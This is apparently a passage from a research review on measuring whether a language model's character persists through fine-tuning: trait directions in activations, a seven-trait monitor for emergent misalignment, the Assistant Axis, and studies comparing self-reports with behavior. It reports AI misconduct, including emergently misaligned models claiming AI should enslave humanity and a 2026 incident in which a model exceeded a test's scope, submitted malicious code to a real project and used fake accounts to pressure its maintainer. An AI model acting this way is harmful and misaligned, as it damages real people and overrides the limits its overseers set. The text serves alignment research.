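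A direction can also reflect the wording of the prompts instead of the trait. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used paraphrases to test for this. For each trait, they collected 500 pairs of texts, with each pair showing a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation. They then looked for single features, which are directions found by a separate network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

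The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high-trait texts and 31 of the low-trait ones. After the texts were rewritten with different vocabulary and sentence structure, the counts were 349 and 20. For neuroticism, the count fell from 322 to 252 in the high-trait texts and rose from 48 to 101 in the low-trait ones, so part of what that feature detected was probably wording. All five features still distinguished high-trait from low-trait texts in the rewritten versions.

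### Seven directions as an alarm for misalignment

Nghiem and colleagues used projections to detect emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They built directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that opposed it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on each side. They computed all seven directions from the model before fine-tuning and kept them fixed.

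They then fine-tuned four open models with low-rank adapters. Every 10 training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, such as "What's your favorite type of music and why?" They computed how far its average activation had moved along each direction, which gave a reading of seven numbers for each checkpoint.

Each checkpoint also answered 72 open-ended questions so that these readings could be connected to behavior. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment out of 100, and the misalignment rate was the share of usable answers that scored below 30. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if its rate was above 6%, or about five bad answers out of 72.

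For each model, the researchers trained a regressor to predict the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. The training data came from 156 checkpoints of that model, fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary math, or a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful answers. They tested the four regressors on 468 checkpoints in total, from runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations.

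The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised a false alarm on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Monitors built from other information did worse:

| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along a single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
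| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of directions also mattered. Seven directions for qualities such as formality, humor and warmth missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The alarm came at or before the 6% threshold in 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous. It came at the same checkpoint as the behavioral change in 16 of those runs and earlier in only four. It is therefore more useful for choosing which checkpoints to give a full behavioral test than for advance warning. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the threshold.

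The test data were partly familiar, since financial advice and misinformation resemble the bad medical advice used in calibration. When the researchers removed all harmful advice from the calibration data but added other datasets, including one on reckless sports, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the sports data, it missed 68%. This second removal left the monitor almost no dangerous checkpoints to learn from for three of the four models.

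### Large drift without misalignment

In the calibration runs, one main axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven trait readings. Movement along it mostly combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking. Distance along this axis is an unreliable measure of how much a model's character has deteriorated. Two Llama runs moved about the same distance, but the one trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, while the one trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%. The full monitor could distinguish the two runs because their readings on the seven separate traits differed.

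Harmless training can also cause a lot of drift. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on reckless and safety-conscious stories about extreme sports, written for the same prompts. In the Llama model, the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the misalignment rate was zero after the safe stories and 22.2% after the reckless ones. Across all four models, the seven-trait monitor made few mistakes in this experiment, but it missed four of the eight dangerous Qwen checkpoints.

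The training method also affects what a given amount of drift means. With low-rank adapters, drift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps. When the researchers updated all the model's weights, drift leveled off by step 10, so its size no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. The monitor calibrated on adapters still ranked these checkpoints fairly well by danger, but at its original threshold it missed 21.7% of the dangerous ones. In the main test, just rewording the prompts used to build the directions raised the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed from 1.8% to 8.8%.

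The trait directions overlap, so their readings are hard to interpret separately. A monitor that used only the honesty direction missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, but this doesn't mean that the models had mainly become dishonest. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven traits as a joint set of coordinates, not as separate tests of behavior. A developer who found a lower honesty reading after fine-tuning would still need a behavioral test to learn whether the model lied more.

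Retention tests start from a model that has already been through character training, which may make a monitor calibrated on ordinary models less reliable. When Nghiem and colleagues started runs from an already misaligned model, their monitor, calibrated on ordinary models, never raised an alarm, and recalibration helped only partly. Character training changes a model differently, but a developer would still need to recheck the monitor at the reference checkpoint. To monitor candor rather than misalignment, the developer would also need example runs in which candor had declined by known amounts.

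### The Assistant Axis and the default persona

The seven-trait monitor measures chosen traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) instead looked for a direction that distinguishes a model's usual assistant persona from the other characters it can play.

They asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and pirate. Each role answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model removed responses that did not show the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest. They also recorded the model's activations when it answered the same questions as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

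Assistant Axis = average activation as itself − average over the fully played roles

The roles also varied most along a similar line, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. With the most extreme roles at 0 and 1, the default assistant was within 0.03 of one end. It was much closer to the middle on the other nine leading dimensions.

Steering along the axis changed behavior. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful responses to prompts designed to make the model adopt a harmful persona.

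The axis seems to come mostly from pretraining. Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of base models and prompted the models with phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings.

To test retention, researchers could take the axis from the reference checkpoint and project activations from both the reference and later checkpoints onto it, using the same prompts. A much lower projection at the later checkpoint would suggest that its default persona had become less like the original assistant. Lu and colleagues studied how models move along the axis within a conversation, but didn't run this test. They suggest tracking the effects of training data as future work.

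Their results show that the choice of prompts would matter. Requests for code or editing kept models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own consciousness moved them away from it. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position. A test that used only coding prompts might therefore miss that fine-tuning had made it easier to move a model away from its default persona.

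Even a stable position on the axis is weak evidence of which traits the assistant has. For example, a frank assistant and a flattering one could be equally far from a pirate persona. Distance from the assistant also doesn't show which persona has replaced it. In one experiment, a position farther from the assistant end in the first turn correlated with more harmful answers in the second (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But the "demon" persona gave more harmful answers than the "angel" persona, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

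### Directions that persist through training

*Tracing Persona Vectors* suggests that trait directions can last a long time, so a direction from the reference checkpoint may still be useful after further training. It built directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description.

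Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions at the end of pretraining, but early directions still pushed the finished assistant toward the intended traits.

One exception is Apertus, a second open model, in which "evil" directions taken from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. In OLMo-3, sadism became more common during pretraining in the responses used to build the "evil" direction, so "evil" directions from different points in pretraining did not represent exactly the same behavior.

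Post-training changed how strongly the model responded to steering. The same directions could still steer the model after direct preference optimization, but they produced less evil and sycophantic text than after supervised fine-tuning.

### Keeping an old direction or fitting a new one

When researchers measure a later checkpoint, they can keep the direction from the reference checkpoint or build a new one from the later checkpoint's own activations. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, defines two measures that help with this choice. Direction stability is the cosine similarity between the directions fitted to the two checkpoints:

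direction stability = cos(d_reference, d_later)

Representation drift measures how much the activations for the same inputs have changed, whatever the trait:

representation drift = 1 − average over inputs of cos(h_reference, h_later)

Nabi compared the directions that separate reasoning questions from factual recall questions in a small Qwen model and in a public version trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. Across the network's 28 layers, direction stability averaged only 0.45. Representation drift averaged 0.24 and reached 0.51 at the last layer. Although the direction had changed, the information was still there. A classifier fitted to each model's activations at its best layer distinguished the two kinds of question almost perfectly, with an accuracy of 99.75% before the training and 99.5% after it.

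The result comes from one model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the distinction isn't a character trait. A simple classifier using only the words in the questions reached 96% accuracy, so the directions may partly reflect vocabulary. Nabi also didn't do the reinforcement learning, so other differences between the two models could have contributed. The result still shows that researchers can't assume a direction stays the same after fine-tuning.

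In the two-dimensional example, the original direction for candor was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the direction moves, so that at a later checkpoint the difference between the candid and evasive averages is (5, 0). The difference is as large as before, but its direction is now (1, 0), and the direction stability is 0.6. Along the old direction, the gap between candid and evasive prompts is only 0.6 × 5 = 3, so a readout along the old direction would show only 60% of any change along the new one. A judge that misses some cases understates changes in a similar way.

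Fitting a new direction restores the full gap of 5, but the two checkpoints' projections are then measured along different directions, so subtracting one from the other no longer gives the change in the trait. The Assistant Axis is an extreme example because it runs from the average role to the model's own default. If researchers refit it at each checkpoint, the default will always be at the assistant end, even if fine-tuning has turned the default persona into a pirate.

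For a retention test, it makes sense to keep the reference direction and check that it still works by rerunning the candid and evasive prompts at the later checkpoint. If the direction separates them about as widely as before, a change in the projection on neutral prompts is easier to interpret. If the gap has shrunk, fitting a new direction can show whether the activations still represent the distinction along a different direction. The gap could also shrink because the later model follows system prompts less closely, and reading its answers would help to check this.

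In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give evidence that a fixed direction can remain informative during fine-tuning. They studied how a model becomes more malicious when trained on plain number sequences written by another model that was told to behave maliciously. They computed a reference direction before this training and kept it fixed, but they measured movement from the probabilities the model gave to certain answers rather than from activations. Penalizing movement along the direction reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. The link between the initial signal in the training data and later behavior was clear in their Qwen model but weak in Llama.

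### From a direction to a character

Researchers use trait directions to support three claims about a later checkpoint. With candor, for example, the first claim is that they can read the trait from the checkpoint's activations, because these differ between candid and evasive prompts. The second is that they can steer the trait, because adding the direction makes the answers more candid. The third is that the model is candid by default, when nobody prompts or steers it to be, and this is the claim that matters for retention.

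A model can meet the first two conditions without meeting the last. An actor who can play both an honest character and a liar knows the difference, but that doesn't show whether the actor is honest offstage. Nabi's classifiers show only that a distinction can be read from activations, and the early directions in *Tracing Persona Vectors* show only that steering works.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) shows how often a model's behavior under steering differs from its default behavior. The study covers 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 with and without steering. A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it, and as steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10.

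In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable and 24 were natural. Sycophancy and hyperbole, for example, were largely absent from its default answers but easy to produce by steering. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The exact counts depend on the judge, gpt-oss-20b, which also scored its own answers.

These results make it harder to use steering to measure retention. A trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, so successful character training could make steering look less effective. If steering toward candor has a smaller effect at a later checkpoint, the direction may have stopped working, or the model may have become more candid by default. Researchers need the score without steering to tell which happened.

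A later checkpoint may still be able to express a trait even if a developer can't extract a direction for it. Zeng and colleagues couldn't build an "evil" direction for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples they needed. But a direction taken from a fine-tuned version of the model did produce the trait in the original.

The projection on neutral prompts comes closest to measuring default character, because it records the model's state when nobody has asked for the trait. Researchers still have to check it against behavior, as Nghiem and colleagues did with their 72 questions. It also matters which behavior they check, because a fine-tuning experiment discussed later found almost perpendicular directions for harmful behavior and for a model's assessment of its own harmfulness.

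## Comparisons of self-report and behavior across finished models

Questionnaires cost the least of the four kinds of instrument. If a model's answers about itself reliably predict what it does, a developer has little reason to run behavioral tests on every checkpoint. Researchers have mostly tested whether the answers predict behavior by giving finished models a questionnaire and a set of tasks, then checking whether the scores agree.

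### Steady answers that predicted little

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first examined how training changes models' answers to self-report questionnaires. They gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation (self-control and working toward goals) to six open base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Every model answered each item 27 times, with varying system prompts, temperatures and random seeds.

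The tuned models rated themselves about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness than the base models did, half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness and one standard deviation lower in neuroticism. Their answers also varied less, by 40.0% on the Big Five and 45.1% on self-regulation, although the drop for agreeableness alone was not significant. Their traits also correlated more as they do in people. For example, self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism. Taken alone, these self-reports might suggest that instruction tuning had given the models stable personalities.

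The researchers then tested 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, they used the Columbia Card Task, in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards win points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards means taking more risk.
- For sycophancy, they adapted Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. The model answers a moral dilemma that has no objectively correct answer, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion in front. The score records whether the model switches to the user's side.
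- For honesty, they measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model answers factual questions, half of which mention invented things, and states its confidence. It then reviews the answer and states its confidence again. One score compares the first confidence rating with the model's accuracy, and another compares the two ratings with each other.
- For implicit bias, they used a word-association test. The model matches terms for two social groups, such as typically white and typically Black names, with words like "good" and "bad", and the score shows how lopsided the matches are.

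Research on people suggests which way most of the links between traits and these tasks should run. Extraverts tend to take more risks, for instance, and people with more self-regulation tend to stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the human direction, which is about what chance would give. The share was somewhat higher in larger models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the figure for Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

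These percentages for single models depend on how each model's scores varied with the system prompt, temperature and seed. For example, the analysis tests whether a model turned over fewer cards under the settings in which it rated itself as more self-controlled. A finished model's character probably varies little between random seeds, so there may have been little real variation for the questionnaire to predict.

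In a second experiment, Han and colleagues created more variation by prompting the models to adopt an especially agreeable or especially self-regulated persona. They then tested which scores predicted that a model had a persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 50, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. The researchers tried three versions of the persona prompts, and at least one produced a small but significant effect on sycophancy, with odds about 1.4 times as high. The self-regulation persona had no significant effect on the card game with any of the three versions.

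### Asking about one specific behavior

An agreeable model might still hold firm on a moral dilemma, just as a warm and considerate person can have firm opinions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The weak results in *The Personality Illusion*, by largely the same team, could therefore reflect the choice of questionnaire.

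Psychologists predict behavior better when they ask about a specific act than when they ask about general traits. A Big Five item would ask only whether the respondent is a cautious person, while a question based on the Theory of Planned Behavior names the action and the setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." The theory holds that people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, what others seem to expect, and how much control they feel they have. In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

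Kocielnik and colleagues wrote questions of this kind for the same four tasks and tested 11 models. Each questionnaire described one of two opposite approaches to a task, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. In one setup, the model answered the questions and then did the task in the same conversation, with no instruction to be consistent. In the other, it did the two in separate conversations with the same system prompt, temperature and seed.

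The table gives the correlation between self-report and behavior within each model, averaged over the models. For honesty, the self-report is the model's attitude toward reporting its confidence accurately. For sycophancy and the card game, it is the model's stated intention. The last column shows whether the behavior was similar in the two arrangements.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Similarity of behavior |
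|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the pooled correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, which is in the range for people. Big Five scores did not predict behavior under the same conditions. The best trait's correlation on those three tasks was only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and only one of the three ran in the expected direction. The choice of questionnaire therefore matters, because specific questions can detect a link that broad ones miss.

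A model that does the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire can read its own answers, which can act as a weak instruction. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate an approach tended to adopt it. Users of a deployed model don't begin by giving it a questionnaire, so giving the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations is the more realistic test.

The models' self-reports of sycophancy were fairly similar in both arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other. In some models the behavior reversed almost completely, with a correlation of −0.96 for Qwen 235B. Answering the questionnaire had apparently changed how the models behaved.

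For implicit bias, the correlation between self-report and behavior held across conversations, but it was negative. When a model stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias, its associations were more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who are highly motivated to suppress a bias, whose stated attitudes and automatic associations often diverge. A stable negative correlation can still be useful for prediction, but a developer who took the model's answers at face value would predict the opposite of its behavior.

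The strongest evidence for self-report comes from honesty, where most of the correlation remained after the separation. The researchers call even this result provisional, because they could not run one of their checks for response style on the honesty task. Both parts of the test also used the same system prompt, and a prompt that affected both a model's stated attitude and its confidence ratings would produce some correlation by itself.

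The results also varied a lot by model. With all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. The correlation for Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 in separate ones, even though a Qwen model of that size had the best result in *The Personality Illusion*. A questionnaire that works for one model may therefore be useless for another, and a good result within one conversation doesn't show which models it will work for.

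Kocielnik and colleagues also repeated the test with 30 detailed personas. The personas made self-reports more stable across conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. They did not create a link between self-report and behavior in any model that lacked one, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. As in the earlier study, the personas changed the models' self-descriptions more reliably than their choices.

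### A questionnaire written for language models

Even a specific question may use concepts that suit people better than models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

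Contreras then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. It produced five traits, covering 100 of the items:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (being original, confident and opinionated)
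- verbosity (adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help)

The questionnaire was very consistent by the usual standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every trait, and the two halves of the data gave nearly the same five groups.

To measure behavior, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday prompts that invited the traits without requiring them, and collected five answers to each. Three judge models rated the 2,500 answers for the five traits, but no judge rated answers from its own company's models. A group of 151 people also rated a sample of 300 answers. The table shows how the resulting scores correlated across the 25 models.

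| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The human raters and the judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports had almost no relation to the human ratings. For example, Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but human raters rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

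Noise in the human ratings could explain some of this, because an unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything. The limit is approximately:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of human ratings)

The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfectly reliable and accurate self-report could therefore have correlated with them at almost 0.8. The actual correlation was −0.14, and the gap is too large to be explained by noise in the ratings.

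Verbosity is a partial exception. Its human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits the correlation to about 0.56, so the observed 0.40 is 71% of the maximum. But self-rated verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a model's answers (0.12). It correlated more with how often a model offered further help (0.35), so the self-ratings may reflect unrequested extras better than answer length. The 0.40 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras calculates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models.

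Sixty of the 300 items described a situation and offered four possible responses instead of asking for a rating. Models that scored high on the ratings for a tendency were no more likely to score high on the situations written for it (the average correlation was −0.07), so the two forms of self-report did not agree with each other. Part of the gap between self-report and behavior may come from the rating format, which is very unlike the conversations in which Contreras measured behavior.

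### When judges agree with self-report and people do not

For responsiveness, self-report agreed with the judges (0.53) and the judges agreed with people (0.59), but self-report hardly agreed with people (0.18).

Two scores that each correlate with a third don't have to correlate with each other. If a single quality explained all three scores, the correlation between self-report and human ratings would be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about 0.31. A lower correlation suggests that the judges' ratings have two components, one shared with the human ratings and another shared with the models' self-reports.

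Similar training is one way this could happen. Suppose many companies' training rewards replies that begin by restating the user's goal. Models trained heavily this way would often restate the goal and might also learn to describe themselves as attentive. A judge model with similar training could give credit for the habit, while human readers see it as padding. The judge would still agree with people about other features of the replies, such as whether they addressed the question.

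Contreras considered some simpler explanations. Adjusting for the answers' length, formatting and use of exclamation marks raised the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings to 0.67. Judges never rated their own company's models, so they could not have favored them. The cause remains unknown. With only 25 models, the difference between 0.18 and 0.31 could be due to chance, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive rather than established.

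If the pattern is real, a developer measuring retention might find a correlation of 0.53 between a questionnaire and a judge model's ratings and wrongly conclude that both measure the model's helpfulness. Using several judges would not reveal the error if they all shared the same bias. Only the human ratings showed that the agreement might have another source.

### Matching the questions to the tasks

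In *The Personality Illusion*, questionnaire items and tasks were often only loosely related. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) linked them much more closely by building each test from the statement it was meant to check. The researchers rewrote questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice. For example, an item about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a recommendation that people who are upset with someone try to do so.

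The researchers then used a language model to turn each of 155 statements into 16 situational judgment tests. Each test is a short request for advice with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one example, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. After three people reviewed every test, 2,262 remained. Ten other people chose the action they preferred.

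In the study, 25 models each answered every request 20 times. They replied in their own words but had to recommend one of the two actions in at most two sentences. A judge model recorded which action each reply recommended. This is much easier than scoring a trait from 0 to 100, and the judge's labels matched the researchers' on all 100 replies in a sample.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared this advice with self-report only in situations where fewer than 70% of people agreed on the better action. When one action is clearly better, a model may recommend it regardless of its general tendency. For example, a model that generally favors seeing the other side might reasonably advise against it when the other person's opinion is harmful, and this would not make its self-report wrong.

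All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the self-ratings are wrong, because the questionnaire covers people's decisions in general, while the tests present close dilemmas. Someone who usually favors thinking before acting could still recommend acting quickly in half of the close cases.

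The rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on where the midpoint of either scale lies. If self-report were informative, the models that rated themselves as more impulsive should have given more impulsive advice. They often did not, and the same was true of the other three traits. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested whether, within each model, the advice most often followed the statements the model endorsed most strongly. That relationship was inconsistent too, and for several traits it was negative.

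Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, chose tasks closer to ordinary use. They gave 17 models established scales for sexism, racism and moral values, and paired each scale with a task in which the same attitude could do harm or affect advice:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words tied to gender stereotypes.
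- For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to people moving to large American cities. The researchers compared the recommendations for users who differed only in whether they said they were Black or white.
- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

The scales did well on some of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as a group of 144 people did. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, as theory and research on people predict. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options on the sexism scale, Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer only 19% of the time.

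The scores still did not predict behavior. Correlations between the scales and the tasks were either weakly positive or negative across 16 models, excluding Centaur, which did not follow the task instructions well enough. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women often praised their warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can count against women in hiring.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements, such as the claim that women are too easily offended, trigger responses learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A model can learn to reject the statement without changing how it writes about women. This is another example of the problem of socially approved answers, and it could affect decisions about which model to deploy.

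The negative correlations may also have another cause. Within several model families, larger models scored lower on the racism scale, but their treatment of Black and white users differed more. On the study's measure of this difference, the Qwen 2.5 models' scores rose steadily with size, from 0.86 to 3.21, while the smallest Gemma model scored only 0.01. A very small model may have learned too little about a city's neighborhoods to steer anyone toward the richer ones. If so, part of the difference in behavior between models reflects knowledge rather than attitudes. This problem would matter much less when comparing two checkpoints of the same model.

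### A harm that a model could identify when asked

In a more serious case from 2026, a model's actions did not match its statements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The test allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off and that in 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

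Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran simulated versions of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

Those answers are about an action, so unlike questionnaire ratings, they are not self-reports of character. The case is still relevant because a developer might hope that a model that recognizes harm when asked would also avoid causing it. During the task, Mythos 5 often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It may therefore have judged the same situation differently while acting than when asked about it. A direct question about harm would not have revealed how it would reason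 during the attack.

### What a ranking of models cannot settle

Most of this evidence counts against questionnaires, but none of these studies followed a model through further training. A questionnaire that ranks models poorly could still detect a change within one of them.

In the made-up example below, two models rate their own candor from 1 to 5, and a behavioral probe records how often each points out a serious error in a user's plan.

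| | Self-rated candor | Errors pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, reference checkpoint | 4.5 | 40% |
| Model A, later checkpoint | 3.5 | 20% |
| Model B, reference checkpoint | 3.0 | 70% |
| Model B, later checkpoint | 2.0 | 50% |

The questionnaire ranks the models in the wrong order, because Model A rates itself higher on candor but points out fewer errors. But when the share of errors each model pointed out fell by 20 percentage points, its self-rating fell by one point, so the questionnaire correctly reflected the change within each model.

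This would happen if each model had its own response bias, as Meyer and colleagues found, and later training did not change it. A questionnaire could also fail in the opposite way, separating very frank models from very evasive ones but missing a modest loss of candor in one of them.

The analyses within single models also don't show whether fine-tuning changes behavior along with self-reports. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the prompts and sampling settings, and Taubenfeld and colleagues compared a model's answers to different statements, but neither changed the model's weights. Han and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that the self-reports changed a great deal, but they gave the behavioral tasks only to the tuned models, so their results can't show whether behavior changed too.

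The persona experiments come closest to testing change, since the researchers altered how a model presented itself and then measured both its self-report and its behavior. The persona changed the model's self-reports but left its behavior mostly unchanged. This is a reason to doubt questionnaires, but a persona in a prompt is a temporary instruction, and fine-tuning may affect self-description and behavior differently. To test this, researchers have to change one model's behavior through training and give it the same questionnaire before and after.

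## Fine-tuning experiments that measure the same checkpoints several ways

Several experiments from 2026 come close to this design. In each, researchers fine-tuned a model and then measured both its behavior and its self-description. Most used deliberately harmful training data, which changes behavior so much that a disagreement between measurements is easy to see.

### Emergent misalignment and realignment

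In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) train models such as GPT-4o to write insecure code and analyze the resulting emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Training on wrong trivia answers can have the same effect.

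Realignment is further fine-tuning on correct data to undo misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied it to a model trained on insecure code, and the internal features most responsible for the misalignment became less active. The correct data doesn't have to match the harmful data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired 12 sources of misalignment with 12 realignment datasets, and misalignment was low after realignment in most pairings.

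Some of this apparent recovery may come from the style of the new data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 good examples, and a second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the realigned model again.

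Realignment can also be used to test whether an unwanted trait survives later training. Harmful fine-tuning instills the trait, so the misaligned model serves as the reference checkpoint and realignment is the later training. R is then the share of the added harmfulness that remains after realignment.

### GPT-4.1 before and after realignment

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They trained one copy on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and the other on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. They then realigned the trivia copies with correct answers to the same questions and the programming copies with secure code.

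They took three main measurements at each stage and converted all of them to a scale from 0 to 1:

- For harmfulness, the model answered 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. It answered each prompt ten times, a judge model scored the answers, and only the most harmful one counted.
- For intentions, the model chose between two courses of action in hypothetical situations, such as avoiding harm or accepting it to reach a goal.
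- For self-assessment, the model said whether it was harmful or harmless in four ways. It picked a word, gave a number, rated statements about itself, and followed a rule such as "Harmless agents always answer in French", under which its choice of language revealed its answer. The score is the average of the four.

The study covered 15 models: three originals, six misaligned copies and six realigned ones. Across these models, harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with self-assessment and 0.90 with intentions. The models received no examples of their own behavior before they assessed themselves. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports can be a useful warning sign alongside behavioral tests but can't replace them.

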